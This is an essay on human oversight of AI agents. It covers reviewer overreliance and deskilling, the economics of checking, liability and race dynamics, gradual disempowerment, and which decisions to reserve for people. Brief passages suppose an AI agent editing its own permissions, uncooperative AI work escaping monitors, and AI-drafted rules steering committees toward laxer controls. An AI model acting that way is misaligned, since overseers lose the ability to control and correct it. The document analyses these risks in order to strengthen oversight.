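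*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had been trained in how such models work. Sánchez rates this evidence as no more than a signal, because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

People also trust AI too little. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors who used GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors either did not take its advice or did not know how to get good advice from it. A company that warns its reviewers only about trusting AI too much could make them trust it too little.

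People who trust coding agents too much are often taking a reasonable shortcut. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Claude Code users evidently read the agent's plans, since they reject many of them, but approving a good plan does not show that the agent followed it.

Many rules require a person to oversee AI, and under the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems must stay alert to automation bias. People may not be able to do what these rules require. Gaube and colleagues cite Ben Green's 2022 review of human oversight policies to support the point that in some settings oversight may not be humanly possible. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same review when they object that governance frameworks list the abilities overseers need but hardly address whether anyone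 could use them at every decision.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues combine the three problems in one claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent spend long periods reading its output and little time doing the work, so they gradually lose the knowledge, attention and scepticism the job requires. The researchers add that the damage could spread to the AI system, because developers train models partly on signs of user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next reviewer even less careful.

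Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the separate steps is uneven. It includes the studies of overreliance above, developers' accounts of boredom, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. No participant in these studies did only oversight for a year. The feedback loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it potential. The weaker claim, that people who hand their work to AI become worse at checking it, has good support for beginners and mixed support for experts.

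Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies, most of them borrowed from research on other kinds of automation. Some make reviewers think before they approve, by asking them to record their own view before they see the AI's, or to answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind. Others reduce fatigue through breaks, rotation and shared shifts. The rest include training in how AI fails, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining the remedies and call for research into how well they work with agents. Evidence on some of the remedies already exists.

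### What the remedies achieve

Friction works better when it is rare. A permission prompt is the simplest kind, and Claude Code's users have mostly learned to click through it or switch it off. If the engineer spent a minute writing down her own view of each of 200 actions, it would take her more than three hours a day. If rules and an automated check cleared all but ten, it would take her ten minutes. Assuming this filter sent her every serious fault, she would still see one a week, but among 50 actions instead of 1,000. She would no longer see the actions the filter cleared, so somebody would have to test it. Even well-designed friction may be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance on AI.

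In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the kinds of answer the system tended to get wrong. The workshops didn't measure whether this approach caught more errors, and it would miss errors of a kind nobody expected.

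Breaks and rotation would help only a little if reviewers behaved like Anthropic's testers. Suppose the payments company split the 200 daily actions among four engineers, so that each stayed in the early part of a session. They would catch 17% of the faults instead of 8%, or about eight a year instead of four, and still miss 38. The kind of rotation also matters. The Polish doctors already switched between assisted and unassisted examinations, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but their unassisted detection rate still fell.

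Doctors in Sánchez's review still followed bad AI advice after training in how AI fails, though the training may have reduced the number who did. Practice without AI has a stronger rationale, because it gives people the experience they lose when AI does the work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainers can only teach general strategies for dealing with unfamiliar faults.

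If the engineer gets eight times as much done with AI as without it, practicing without AI for half a day a week reduces her output by nearly 9%. Unaided practice is also hard to enforce. In their first pilot study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people they had told to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%, so they had to switch to another recruitment platform and record screens. Those participants were paid recruits with no stake in learning, but an engineer with a deadline also has a reason to cheat.

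Planted errors are the easiest remedy to try, and they directly measure how well the engineer catches errors. One planted command a day would give her five faults to find each week in addition to the real one, and a month would produce about 20 results. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate at which a computer fails, because the operator will stop trusting it. The company could avoid this by telling the engineer after each planted command that it was a test, whether or not she caught it. She would then also learn what she tends to miss. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers might use the results to judge her performance, and that once a score matters, people may learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

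The evidence supports reducing how much each person reviews and measuring how well they review it. There is less evidence for exercises meant to restore skill. Even the best-placed reviewer in these studies caught fewer than half of the dangerous commands, so the company shouldn't rely on any of these remedies to make approval of individual actions safe.

### Old skills and new ones

Programmers stopped writing machine code long ago, and few people think this makes them worse at using compilers, the programs that now write it for them. By the same reasoning, a person who supervises AI needs to know how to set goals, design tests and interpret evidence about a system, and it does not matter if she can no longer write the code. Mitchell and colleagues consider the related objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results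 for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions she is expected to authorise as they happen.

Some evidence from medicine supports the objection. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with the usual two readers, and had 44% fewer scans to read. If patients do better, a decline in unaided reading may be acceptable. AI may even help doctors learn to work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with detection software performed better in their later, independent colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, although the study covered only six doctors.

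Shen and Tamkin accept part of the argument, since they expect low-level code writing to matter less as AI coding tools spread. Their quiz tested understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, which are skills a supervisor would need. The AI group did worse, most of all at finding errors, so the skills that suffer include ones that supervisors need. The comparison with compilers also depends on agents being as reliable as compilers, whose output programmers almost never have to check, and agents are not yet that reliable.

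How much of the old skill a supervisor needs depends on what she has to do when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over from a failing system, detecting its errors, and working with it to do better than either could alone. Taking over requires all of the old skill. If the payments company can halt its agent and return to yesterday's software within minutes, nobody has to take over, and the engineer only has to notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge makes the same distinction for machines. She recommends automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap, but someone has to be able to keep an aircraft flying.

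Setting goals and judging evidence are skills too, and people keep them only by using them. An auditor who designs her own tests for an AI system practises these skills. If she lets another AI system design the tests and reads its summary, she is in the same position as the engineer who approves commands. Bainbridge doubted that people could do even this higher-level job when a computer had been given decisions because human judgement was not good enough to make them. The supervisor would have to use that same judgement to decide whether the computer's choices were acceptable.

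Most supervisors whom researchers can study today learned their work before AI could do it. Bainbridge noted the same about the first automated plants, where former manual operators were "riding on their skills", something later generations could not do. Some engineers who now approve agents' work spent years debugging by hand. When they retire, their successors will have less of that experience, especially if companies hire fewer beginners, so studies of current staff may overstate how well human supervision will work in ten years.

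## Will competition push people out of the work?

The remedies for lost skill and attention cost money. If the payments company has its engineers work without AI for half a day a week, and keeps hiring beginners for tasks its agent could do, a rival that does neither can charge less. Competition could therefore push people out of work on AI controls even if most of the companies' leaders would rather keep people in those jobs. The extent of this depends largely on who pays for the mistakes that nobody catches.

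### What a human check is worth

Suppose that 1% of the agent's actions on the live payment servers fail, that reviewing an action costs $5 of an engineer's time, and that she catches half of the failures. If each failure costs the company $400 in refunds and repairs, a review saves the company $2 on average (1% × 50% × $400), which is less than it costs. But shops and customers also lose money when payments go wrong. If the total loss per failure is $2,000, a review saves $10 on average, twice what it costs. The company still drops the reviews, because other people bear four fifths of the loss.

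A better agent might fail only once in 1,000 actions. A review is then worth $1, even counting the whole $2,000, and dropping it makes sense for everyone. In both cases, an outsider would see a company under pressure from rivals stop reviewing its AI system. She would need to know how often the agent fails, what share of failures the reviewers catch, and how much a failure costs everybody to tell the harmful cut from the efficient one.

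| Failures per 1,000 actions | Share the reviewer catches | Loss per failure | Value of a $5 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | $400 (the company's part) | $2.00 |
| 10 | 50% | $2,000 (everybody's) | $10.00 |
| 1 | 50% | $2,000 | $1.00 |
| 10 | 8% | $2,000 | $1.60 |
| 1.1 | 50% | $2,000 | $1.10 |

The last two rows use the catch rates from Anthropic's tests of Claude Code. If the engineer caught only 8% of the faults, her reviews would not be worth $5 even if the company paid for all the damage. In the last row, an automated check has already stopped 89% of the failures, so she has few left to find.

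### Doing gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They imagine every task lined up from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and give each a number *i* between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of their model, having AI do task *i* costs

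*i* / *K*,

where *K* grows with computing power and with the knowledge AI systems can draw on. Having a person check the result costs

*w* · *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is how long a mistake in this task takes to come to light, and *S* is the expert's experience. A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, but a bad investment can look good for years. Somebody has to answer for the result all that time, so Catalini and colleagues treat the delay itself as a cost. Experience lowers the cost, because an expert can often foresee how a piece of work will turn out.

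A company automates a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage. It has a person check the result when checking costs less than *B*, the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two conditions sort work into four kinds, which might look like this at the payments company:

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it cheaply | Safe industrial zone: matching payments to invoices | Runaway risk zone: writing fraud rules whose faults take a year to surface |
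| AI does it only at great cost | Human artisan zone: repairing a card reader in a shop | Pure tacit zone: judging whether a new partner will still be reliable in ten years |

As AI improves, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway risk zone to grow because computing power grows fast, while experts take years to train and have limited hours. If people could afford to check only half of all tasks, half of all work would go unchecked once AI could do everything cheaply. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the share of tasks that AI does cheaply and the share that people can afford to check the "measurability gap". It is only a rough gauge of the danger, because tasks that people can afford to check but AI cannot yet do cheaply shrink the gap without reducing the danger.

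Two feedbacks could also make checking itself more expensive, by reducing the supply of people able to do it. Catalini and colleagues call one the "missing junior loop". Experience grows when people do the work or practise it in simulation, and otherwise fades:

yearly change in *S* = *T* + *P* − *d*·*S*,

where *T* is the share of their time people spend on hands-on work, *P* is the share they spend on simulated practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. In the long run, experience settles at (*T* + *P*)/*d*. Suppose programmers spend 40% of their time writing and debugging code, never practise in simulation, and lose experience at a rate of 20% a year. Their experience settles at 2. If AI then cuts their hands-on work to 10%, their experience drifts towards 0.5 and reaches about 1.05 after five years. Checking by then costs nearly twice as much as before, and eventually it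 costs four times as much. To keep experience at 2, programmers would have to spend 30% of their time on simulated practice.

There is some evidence for the first step of this loop. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others, in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where people used AI to replace work, while employment held steady or grew where AI assisted workers. The study measured employment, so we can't tell from it whether companies are already running short of capable checkers.

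The other feedback is the "codifier's curse", in which an auditor's corrections to an AI system's report can become training data for the next system. In the model, the knowledge available to AI grows through ordinary research and also by *β*·*V*, where *V* is the time experts spend checking and *β* is how much of that work computers record. Experts as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but each can earn good money by supplying them and expects a competitor to do so if she refuses.

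This feedback is less clearly harmful than the missing junior loop. If the corrections teach an AI system to audit well, the company needs fewer auditors because they have less to catch. Good records of past failures also help human auditors, who can use them to recognise a fault before it does damage.

A company could appear to close the gap by having AI check AI, which takes only computing time. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because a checker trained on much the same data as the system will miss the same mistakes. They assume that this effect is large but do not measure it. Anthropic's tests suggest that human checkers can share an AI system's blind spots too.

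Catalini and colleagues call human-in-the-loop oversight dynamically unstable. Their equations support a weaker claim, that human checking shrinks if nobody spends more on practice or on tools that reveal mistakes sooner. The paper doesn't estimate how fast it would shrink.

### Making companies pay for failures

The most direct remedy is liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its AI system does. In the worked example, the company would bring back its reviews once each failure cost it more than $1,000, so a court would not even have to charge it for the whole loss. Catalini and colleagues describe the company as choosing the checking budget *B* that minimises

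*C*(*B*) + *ℓ* · (1 − *τ*) · (1 − *s*) · *L*,

where *C*(*B*) is what the checks cost, *ℓ* is the price the company pays for harm, *τ* is how well the AI is aligned, *s* is the share of AI work that the checks cover, and *L* is the amount of AI work. The best budget rises with the price of harm and the amount of AI work, and falls as alignment improves. If nobody makes the company pay, *ℓ* is zero and it spends as little on checking as it can.

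Insurance can do a similar job. An insurer could charge the payments company less if its agent had good controls, and the discount would help pay for those controls. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to start selling guaranteed results instead of software, and to compete on how much risk they can take on. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, so the researchers ask governments to require standard incident reports and usable records of what AI systems did. The researchers also concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the most widespread harms from very capable systems.

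Liability works worst for rare disasters. Suppose each of the agent's actions carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a $10 billion loss, and a review would halve that chance. The review is worth $5 to society. But a company with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than $50 million, so the review is worth 2.5 cents to its owners.

Customers could also insist on human checks. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for work that comes with a trustworthy record of who made and approved it, such as a log that nobody can secretly alter. Without one, buyers can't tell careful work from careless work, and the cheaper careless work drives out the rest. But such a log can prove only that an engineer approved a change at a certain time, not that she read it.

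Some checking also benefits companies that did not pay for it, because they can learn from a rival's published tests and incidents. Each company therefore spends less on checking than would be best for all of them together. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a talk for a California town hall, Wu (2026) suggests that governments fund shared benchmarks, audit trails and incident registries, and calls for supervised apprenticeships in checking. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) adds that practising with AI could compress years of work experience into months, but nobody has yet shown this for auditors. Catalini and colleagues point out that AI can learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly, so simulated practice can bring people up to the current frontier but not beyond it.

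Liability, insurance and demanding customers, like other market pressures, mostly reward checks that work, whether or not people do them. They can therefore prevent harmful cuts in human review, but they will also speed up cuts that make checking more efficient.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

Airlines compete fiercely on price, and many have gone bankrupt. Large airliners still carry at least two pilots, even though the autopilot does most of the flying.

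In the 1950s the cockpit crew of a long-haul airliner might include two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment made the radio operator and navigator unnecessary, and computerised cockpits later made the flight engineer unnecessary too. Pilots' unions fought that last change, but in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of airliners.

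Airliners still have a second pilot because American and European rules require one, so no airline can undercut the others by flying without one. In 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency found that it could not show that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two. Inspectors can enforce the rule by counting pilots. The rule is also cheap to follow. If a second pilot costs $300 an hour and the plane carries 150 passengers, she adds $2 an hour to the cost of carrying each passenger. Airlines also have to pay for regular simulator training, the kind of practice Catalini and colleagues recommend. NASA has collected confidential incident reports from American pilots since the 1970s.

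An audit of a major AI model before release resembles the second pilot in some ways. There are few such audits, the developer can spread the cost over millions of users, and a regulator can see whether one took place. But if an agent's action costs five cents, a $5 review makes it about 100 times as expensive, so a rule requiring people to approve each action would give every company a strong reason to evade it. AI failures are also easier to hide than plane crashes, and a company can often run its agent from a country with looser rules, while an airline has to satisfy the countries it flies to.

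Regulators let airlines drop the flight engineer once they believed that a crew of two was as safe as a crew of three, and the second pilot's job depends on the same kind of judgement. Similarly, a rule requiring human auditors for safety would probably last only as long as they caught problems that AI auditors missed.

### Races between developers and between states

An airline could save money by skipping checks, but a developer racing to build the most capable AI has a further reason to skip them. Doing so saves time, and a lead may grow if each system helps to build the next. Suppose AI progress doubles a company's research capacity every five months, and all its development stops during a month-long audit. A rival that skips one such audit gets about 15% ahead, and one that skips three gets about 50% ahead.

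Real audits usually delay a company by less than that, because it can keep working on other models, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training also suggests that companies can accept short delays despite competition, though pausing for a year would have been much harder.

Catalini and colleagues describe the race between states with a formula in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple, *ψ*, of its rival's. If careful controls slow AI progress, each state gains by weakening them. That result is almost unavoidable because the formula leaves out any damage that a state's badly controlled AI might do to the state itself. Suppose that *ψ* is 1, that a fast state reaches a capability of 10 and a careful one 8, and that each state that goes fast lowers the security of both by 1.5 through expected accidents. Each state still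 does better by going fast, whatever the other does, but if both go fast, each has a security of −3 instead of the 0 it would have if both were careful.

| | State B is careful | State B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| State A is careful | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3.5, B: 0.5 |
| State A goes fast | A: 0.5, B: −3.5 | A: −3, B: −3 |

Each state does better by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast and end up worse off than if both had been careful. An agreement that each side could verify would help both. If a state's own accidents lower its payoff by more than 2, though, it does better by being careful even without an agreement. The outcome therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think their own systems are and how much they fear their rivals.

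EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has modelled a different race, between AI misbehaviour and efforts to find and fix it. There are no competing companies in this model, and the share of effort that goes into safety stays the same throughout. It divides the AI labour that builds new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if later, better audits would flag it and if it tends to pass its faults on to the next generation of systems. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, about 6% in the central estimate. The share of misbehaviour that the controls cover is

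*m* / (*m* + *e*),

where *m* stands for the accumulated means of catching misbehaviour and *e* for the accumulated ways in which it can escape notice. Even if no AI system tries to hide anything, *e* grows, because there is more AI work to watch and more of it is unfamiliar.

The central estimate assumes that 5% of the work is uncooperative at the start and that half of that is visible to monitors. It also assumes that AI labour doubles every five months and that developers take about four months to halve the rate of a known fault. Under these assumptions, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as the start of high risk. The share would stay below 10% if accidents were half as common as estimated, if developers put three times as much effort into monitoring, or if they fixed known faults six times as fast. Faster fixes alone could not bring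 it much below 8%, because developers can only fix faults they have noticed.

Human monitoring work has little effect on the end point in this model. The model holds human labour constant while AI labour keeps growing, so better human monitoring changes only the early years. This follows from the assumed amounts of labour and is not evidence of how good human judgement is. People still decide how much to spend on monitoring, and that decision changes the result a great deal.

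The 25% is not a forecast, because EleutherAI has only weak evidence for several of the inputs and treats all misbehaviour as if it spread to later systems, which it says is untrue today. If only a tenth of it spread, the uncooperative share would be about 1.5%. For every simulated future that ended well, another ended badly even though its observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the rate in the good one. A developer under competitive pressure might cite a clean record as a reason to cut its audits, but it could be on either path.

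### If institutions need people less

Rules that bind every competitor, like the one about pilots, depend on governments that want to make and enforce them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people, and that this need could disappear.

People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work instead, people lose the influence that came from being needed. Their deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike puts no pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with AI. AI systems would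 also be better than people at pursuing whatever institutions already reward, including things that are bad for people.

Losses in one institution would then spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, and the new laws could make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose the ability to direct resources or events, and perhaps to secure what they need to live. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as companies and governments that keep strict human oversight lose ground to those that do not.

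The argument applies fairly directly to AI controls. A regulator who requires audits answers to ministers, and ministers answer to voters. If most tax revenue came from a few AI companies, ministers would have more reason to listen when those companies complained about the audits.

People might lose their influence over audits before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI alone. If the person in such a team mostly passes on what the AI produces, the team may win business and still drift away from what people value. For example, an auditor at one firm could sign twenty AI-written reports a day while a rival's auditor spends a week investigating a single system.

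Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of what happens when governments do not depend on their citizens' labour. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that such states, including Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, have little incentive to look after their citizens. The paper overstates the comparison by saying that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one, which fits the paper's advice to pass protective laws early, while governments still need their citizens.

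The argument has several critics. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still receive income from the companies, land and machines they own. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. The critique therefore expects power to end up with a small number of owners and officials, and considers it about ten times less likely than that for everyone to lose power even though AI is aligned. It argues that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the states that host them ought to be able to stop before losing control themselves, because they deal with one another repeatedly and could ask honest AI advisers where their rivalry was leading.

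*Also very rough response*, a reply to the critique, argues that much depends on what "aligned" means, because an AI system that does what its developer wants could still help disempower everyone else, and perhaps eventually the developer. The reply also doubts that ordinary people could easily hold a share of such an economy through index funds, which own part of every listed company.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that defends letting AI agents operate through their own companies, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People probably would keep the vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to have less influence once governments no longer need the voters. The reply does not explain why they would be wrong.

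Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that in accounts of gradual disempowerment every feedback loop makes matters worse, and hardly anyone organises against it. How people interpret a new technology affects what happens to it, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, though it doesn't show who would win. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies with growing economic power would work against it. Jedlička also counts countermovements and lock-in among the forces that shape the result.

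If power ends up with a few owners and officials, as the critics forecast, people will still decide what AI systems may do, but most of the people affected will have no part in those decisions.

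## Which decisions could be reserved for people, and when does reserving them fail?

In an English murder trial, the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty, even if the judge would have weighed the evidence better. A company can likewise reserve some decisions about AI, meaning that by rule only a person or a group of people such as a board may make them. The payments company could let AI systems do nearly all the work on its controls and still reserve a few decisions for its staff and its board. Competition might push the company to drop this rule, but the rule would still have a point if AI became better at the work, because it never depended on people being better. However, people can have the power to decide and still have little effect on the result, so the rule's value depends largely on which decisions the company reserves and how people make them.

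### Rules for changing rules

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher Hart (1961) distinguishes rules of conduct, which set out what people must and must not do, from rules about those rules. He imagines a community that has only rules of conduct, with no legislature, courts or officials. Its members have no way to settle doubts about what the rules are, no way to change them deliberately, and nobody to determine whether someone has broken one. Hart's remedy for each problem is a rule about rules. A rule of recognition identifies which rules count, a rule of change gives someone the power to add or remove rules, and a rule of adjudication gives someone the power to decide whether someone has broken a rule.

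At the payments company, "the agent may not open the table of card numbers" is a rule of conduct. "Only the head of security and her deputy may edit the permission rules" is a rule of change. The company also needs a rule of recognition, for instance that only the rules in the managed settings file are in force, even if an engineer has typed something different to the agent. And it needs someone, perhaps the board after hearing from the auditors, to decide whether a control has failed.

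The rule of change matters most, because whoever can change the rules can undo any of them. If the agent could edit its own permissions, it could remove the ban on opening the card table. Rule changes are also rare enough for people to consider properly. Approving every command can take up most of an engineer's day, but if the permission rules change twice a month, the head of security can spend four hours on each change. A company can't simply freeze its rules, because AI systems keep changing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to updating the document as its processes and legal requirements change.

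Somebody must also be able to change the rule of change. Countries handle this with constitutions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, in a minimal sense, as norms that create, structure and possibly limit a government's authority. Many constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws. The payments company could similarly let the head of security edit the permission rules but require a board vote to change who may edit them. A busy head of security then couldn't hand the editing over to the agent without the board's approval.

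*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies the constitutional comparison to the inside of an AI system. It argues that people must decide which parts a system has and which parts can check one another, and that they cannot delegate this decision to the system. For example, a system that merges its reasoning with its store of facts has no separate part that could notice when the two conflict. The claim that people cannot delegate the decision is too strong, since an AI system could propose such a design and a developer could adopt it without reading it. The argument is better taken as a reason to reserve the decision for people.

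### Six decisions

Six decisions seem worth reserving.

| Decision | At the payments company | Work that AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is for | Whether the agent may answer customers' complaints as well as write software | Estimate the costs and benefits of each use |
| How much risk is acceptable | How many wrong payments in a million the company will tolerate | Measure the present rate |
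| Changes to its controls | Whether the agent may delete files without approval | Draft the new rule and list what it would allow |
| Release | Whether a new version goes live | Run the tests and write up the results |
| The choice of auditor | Which firm examines the agent, and on what terms | Compare the firms' past work |
| Stopping and restarting | Whether the agent may run again after an alarm | Halt the agent at the first sign of trouble |

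The first two are judgements about what people want and what they will put up with, so no independent fact that an AI system could discover would settle them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) draws nearly the same line, giving people authority over shared priorities and acceptable risks and leaving AI agents free to choose the means. Research funders now combine decisions about which problems deserve money, which approaches look promising and who is able to pursue them. With AI agents doing the research, people could set the goals and pay for independently confirmed progress, and the agents could choose their own hypotheses and methods.

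*Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that people should have the final say on matters of life, safety and justice, and sorts other decisions by level of risk. At the middle level, AI may propose decisions under human supervision. At the highest level, which includes surgical robots and autonomous weapons, AI only assists and a person decides. The paper also requires that the person's decision take effect. If a doctor disputes a diagnosis, the software has to let her change it and then use the changed version.

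The other four decisions protect the first two. A board can set a limit on wrong payments, but the limit means little if the agent's developer picks an auditor who never measures them. The release decision draws on all the earlier judgements, and companies do sometimes decide against release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The researchers had influence, but the authority to decide lay with the company's leaders, a separation already set out in OpenAI's rules. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the leadership decides.

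If only people may stop an agent, it can do a great deal of damage while they read the alarm. It is safer to let anyone or anything stop the agent, including a simple automatic alarm, and to reserve for people the decision to restart it. OpenAI has a similar policy. When a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, explains that this control is built into the shared computing system, so it works even if the people who set up a job forgot to include an off switch.

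### The power of the drafter

People can decide on rules they did not write. Ministers sign regulations that civil servants have drafted, and a company could let AI draft its controls and have people adopt them. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) describes a related future in which an engineer called Camille no longer spends her nights reading logs. She writes the policies that limit what agents may do, has colleagues co-sign them, and decides on the acts that commit the company. By the book's own account, nobody has measured any of this. Because Camille writes the policies herself, she would have more influence than a colleague who only approved an AI system's draft.

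In many American school districts, officials propose a level of spending and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending falls to a level fixed by law. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) calls the official who writes the proposal the agenda setter and shows how much that official gains from offering voters a single option.

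Suppose the payments company has a safety committee that adopts the agent's permission rules, and that every set of rules falls on a scale from 0 (the agent may do anything) to 100 (it may do nothing). The committee wants 60, and the current rules are at 20. It will accept any draft at least as close to 60 as the current rules, which means anything from 20 to 100. In general, a committee that wants *m*, with a default of *d*, accepts everything between *d* and 2*m* − *d*.

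Now suppose the drafter prefers 25 and proposes it. The committee accepts, because 25 is slightly better than 20. It has used its authority freely and correctly, but the rules are 35 points laxer than it wanted. A drafter who preferred 90 would have got 90. The drafter chooses the outcome, within limits set by the committee's preferences.

This can happen even if the drafter isn't scheming or concealing anything. If an AI system's drafts tend to come out at 25 because its developer trained it to avoid interrupting users, the committee will get 25. A human drafter with a mild preference for convenience would have the same effect. The committee would see no rejected draft, quarrel or other warning sign.

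Romer and Rosenthal assume that officials want to spend as much as they can and that they know what voters will accept. Both assumptions are simplifications, but the main result depends only on the drafter's control over what people vote on. Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The right size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one voters will approve, because they compare the proposal with what they have.

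### Competing drafts, amendments and defaults

If a rival submits a second draft offering the committee 55, the rival wins, because 55 is much closer to 60 than 25 is. The first drafter can then win only by offering something closer still, and both soon end up near 60. The drafters have to be real rivals, because two copies of the same model might offer 25 and 27, and the committee would get 27. The company would do better to commission one draft from an AI system, another from a different developer's system, and occasionally a third from its own engineers.

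The committee could also demand the power to amend, so that it could replace 25 with 60. That works if members can tell that the draft amounts to 25. Real rules aren't labeled with a number, and a member who needs the drafter's summary to understand a 300-page text won't know which line to change. Lupia (1992) models this problem in ballot measures, where voters know the present situation better than the proposal and aren't sure what its author wants. Credible endorsements can then help them. At the payments company, the committee would learn more from the approval of an auditor known to be strict than from the draft's summary.

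The third remedy is to choose a good default, the rule that applies if the committee says no. In the model, making this rule as strict as possible can backfire.

| Rules if the committee refuses | Drafts it will accept | Result if the drafter prefers 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything | 25 |
| 20 | 20 to 100 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 to 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 only | 60 |
| 90 | 30 to 90 | 30 |
| 100 | 20 to 100 | 25 |

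If refusing a draft shuts the agent down completely (100), the committee must choose between lax rules and no payments at all, and it accepts the lax rules. The default protects the committee best when it is one the committee could accept. For example, the agent might keep running but need an engineer's approval for large payments until somebody produces a better draft. A safe default therefore has to be safe for the company's business as well as its customers.

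All of this assumes a single scale. Real rule books cover many subjects, and then even repeated votes may not help. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a drafter who can make one proposal after another, each put to a vote against the previous winner. Suppose the committee has three members who disagree about which parts of the rules matter most.

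| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Current rules | Draft C | Draft B | Draft A |
| Engineering | Draft B | Draft A | Current rules | Draft C |
| Customer service | Draft A | Current rules | Draft C | Draft B |

The drafter likes Draft C best, then B, then A, and likes the current rules least. Draft A beats the current rules, B beats A, and C beats B, each by two votes to one. The committee has now adopted Draft C through three proper votes, though every member prefers the original rules to it.

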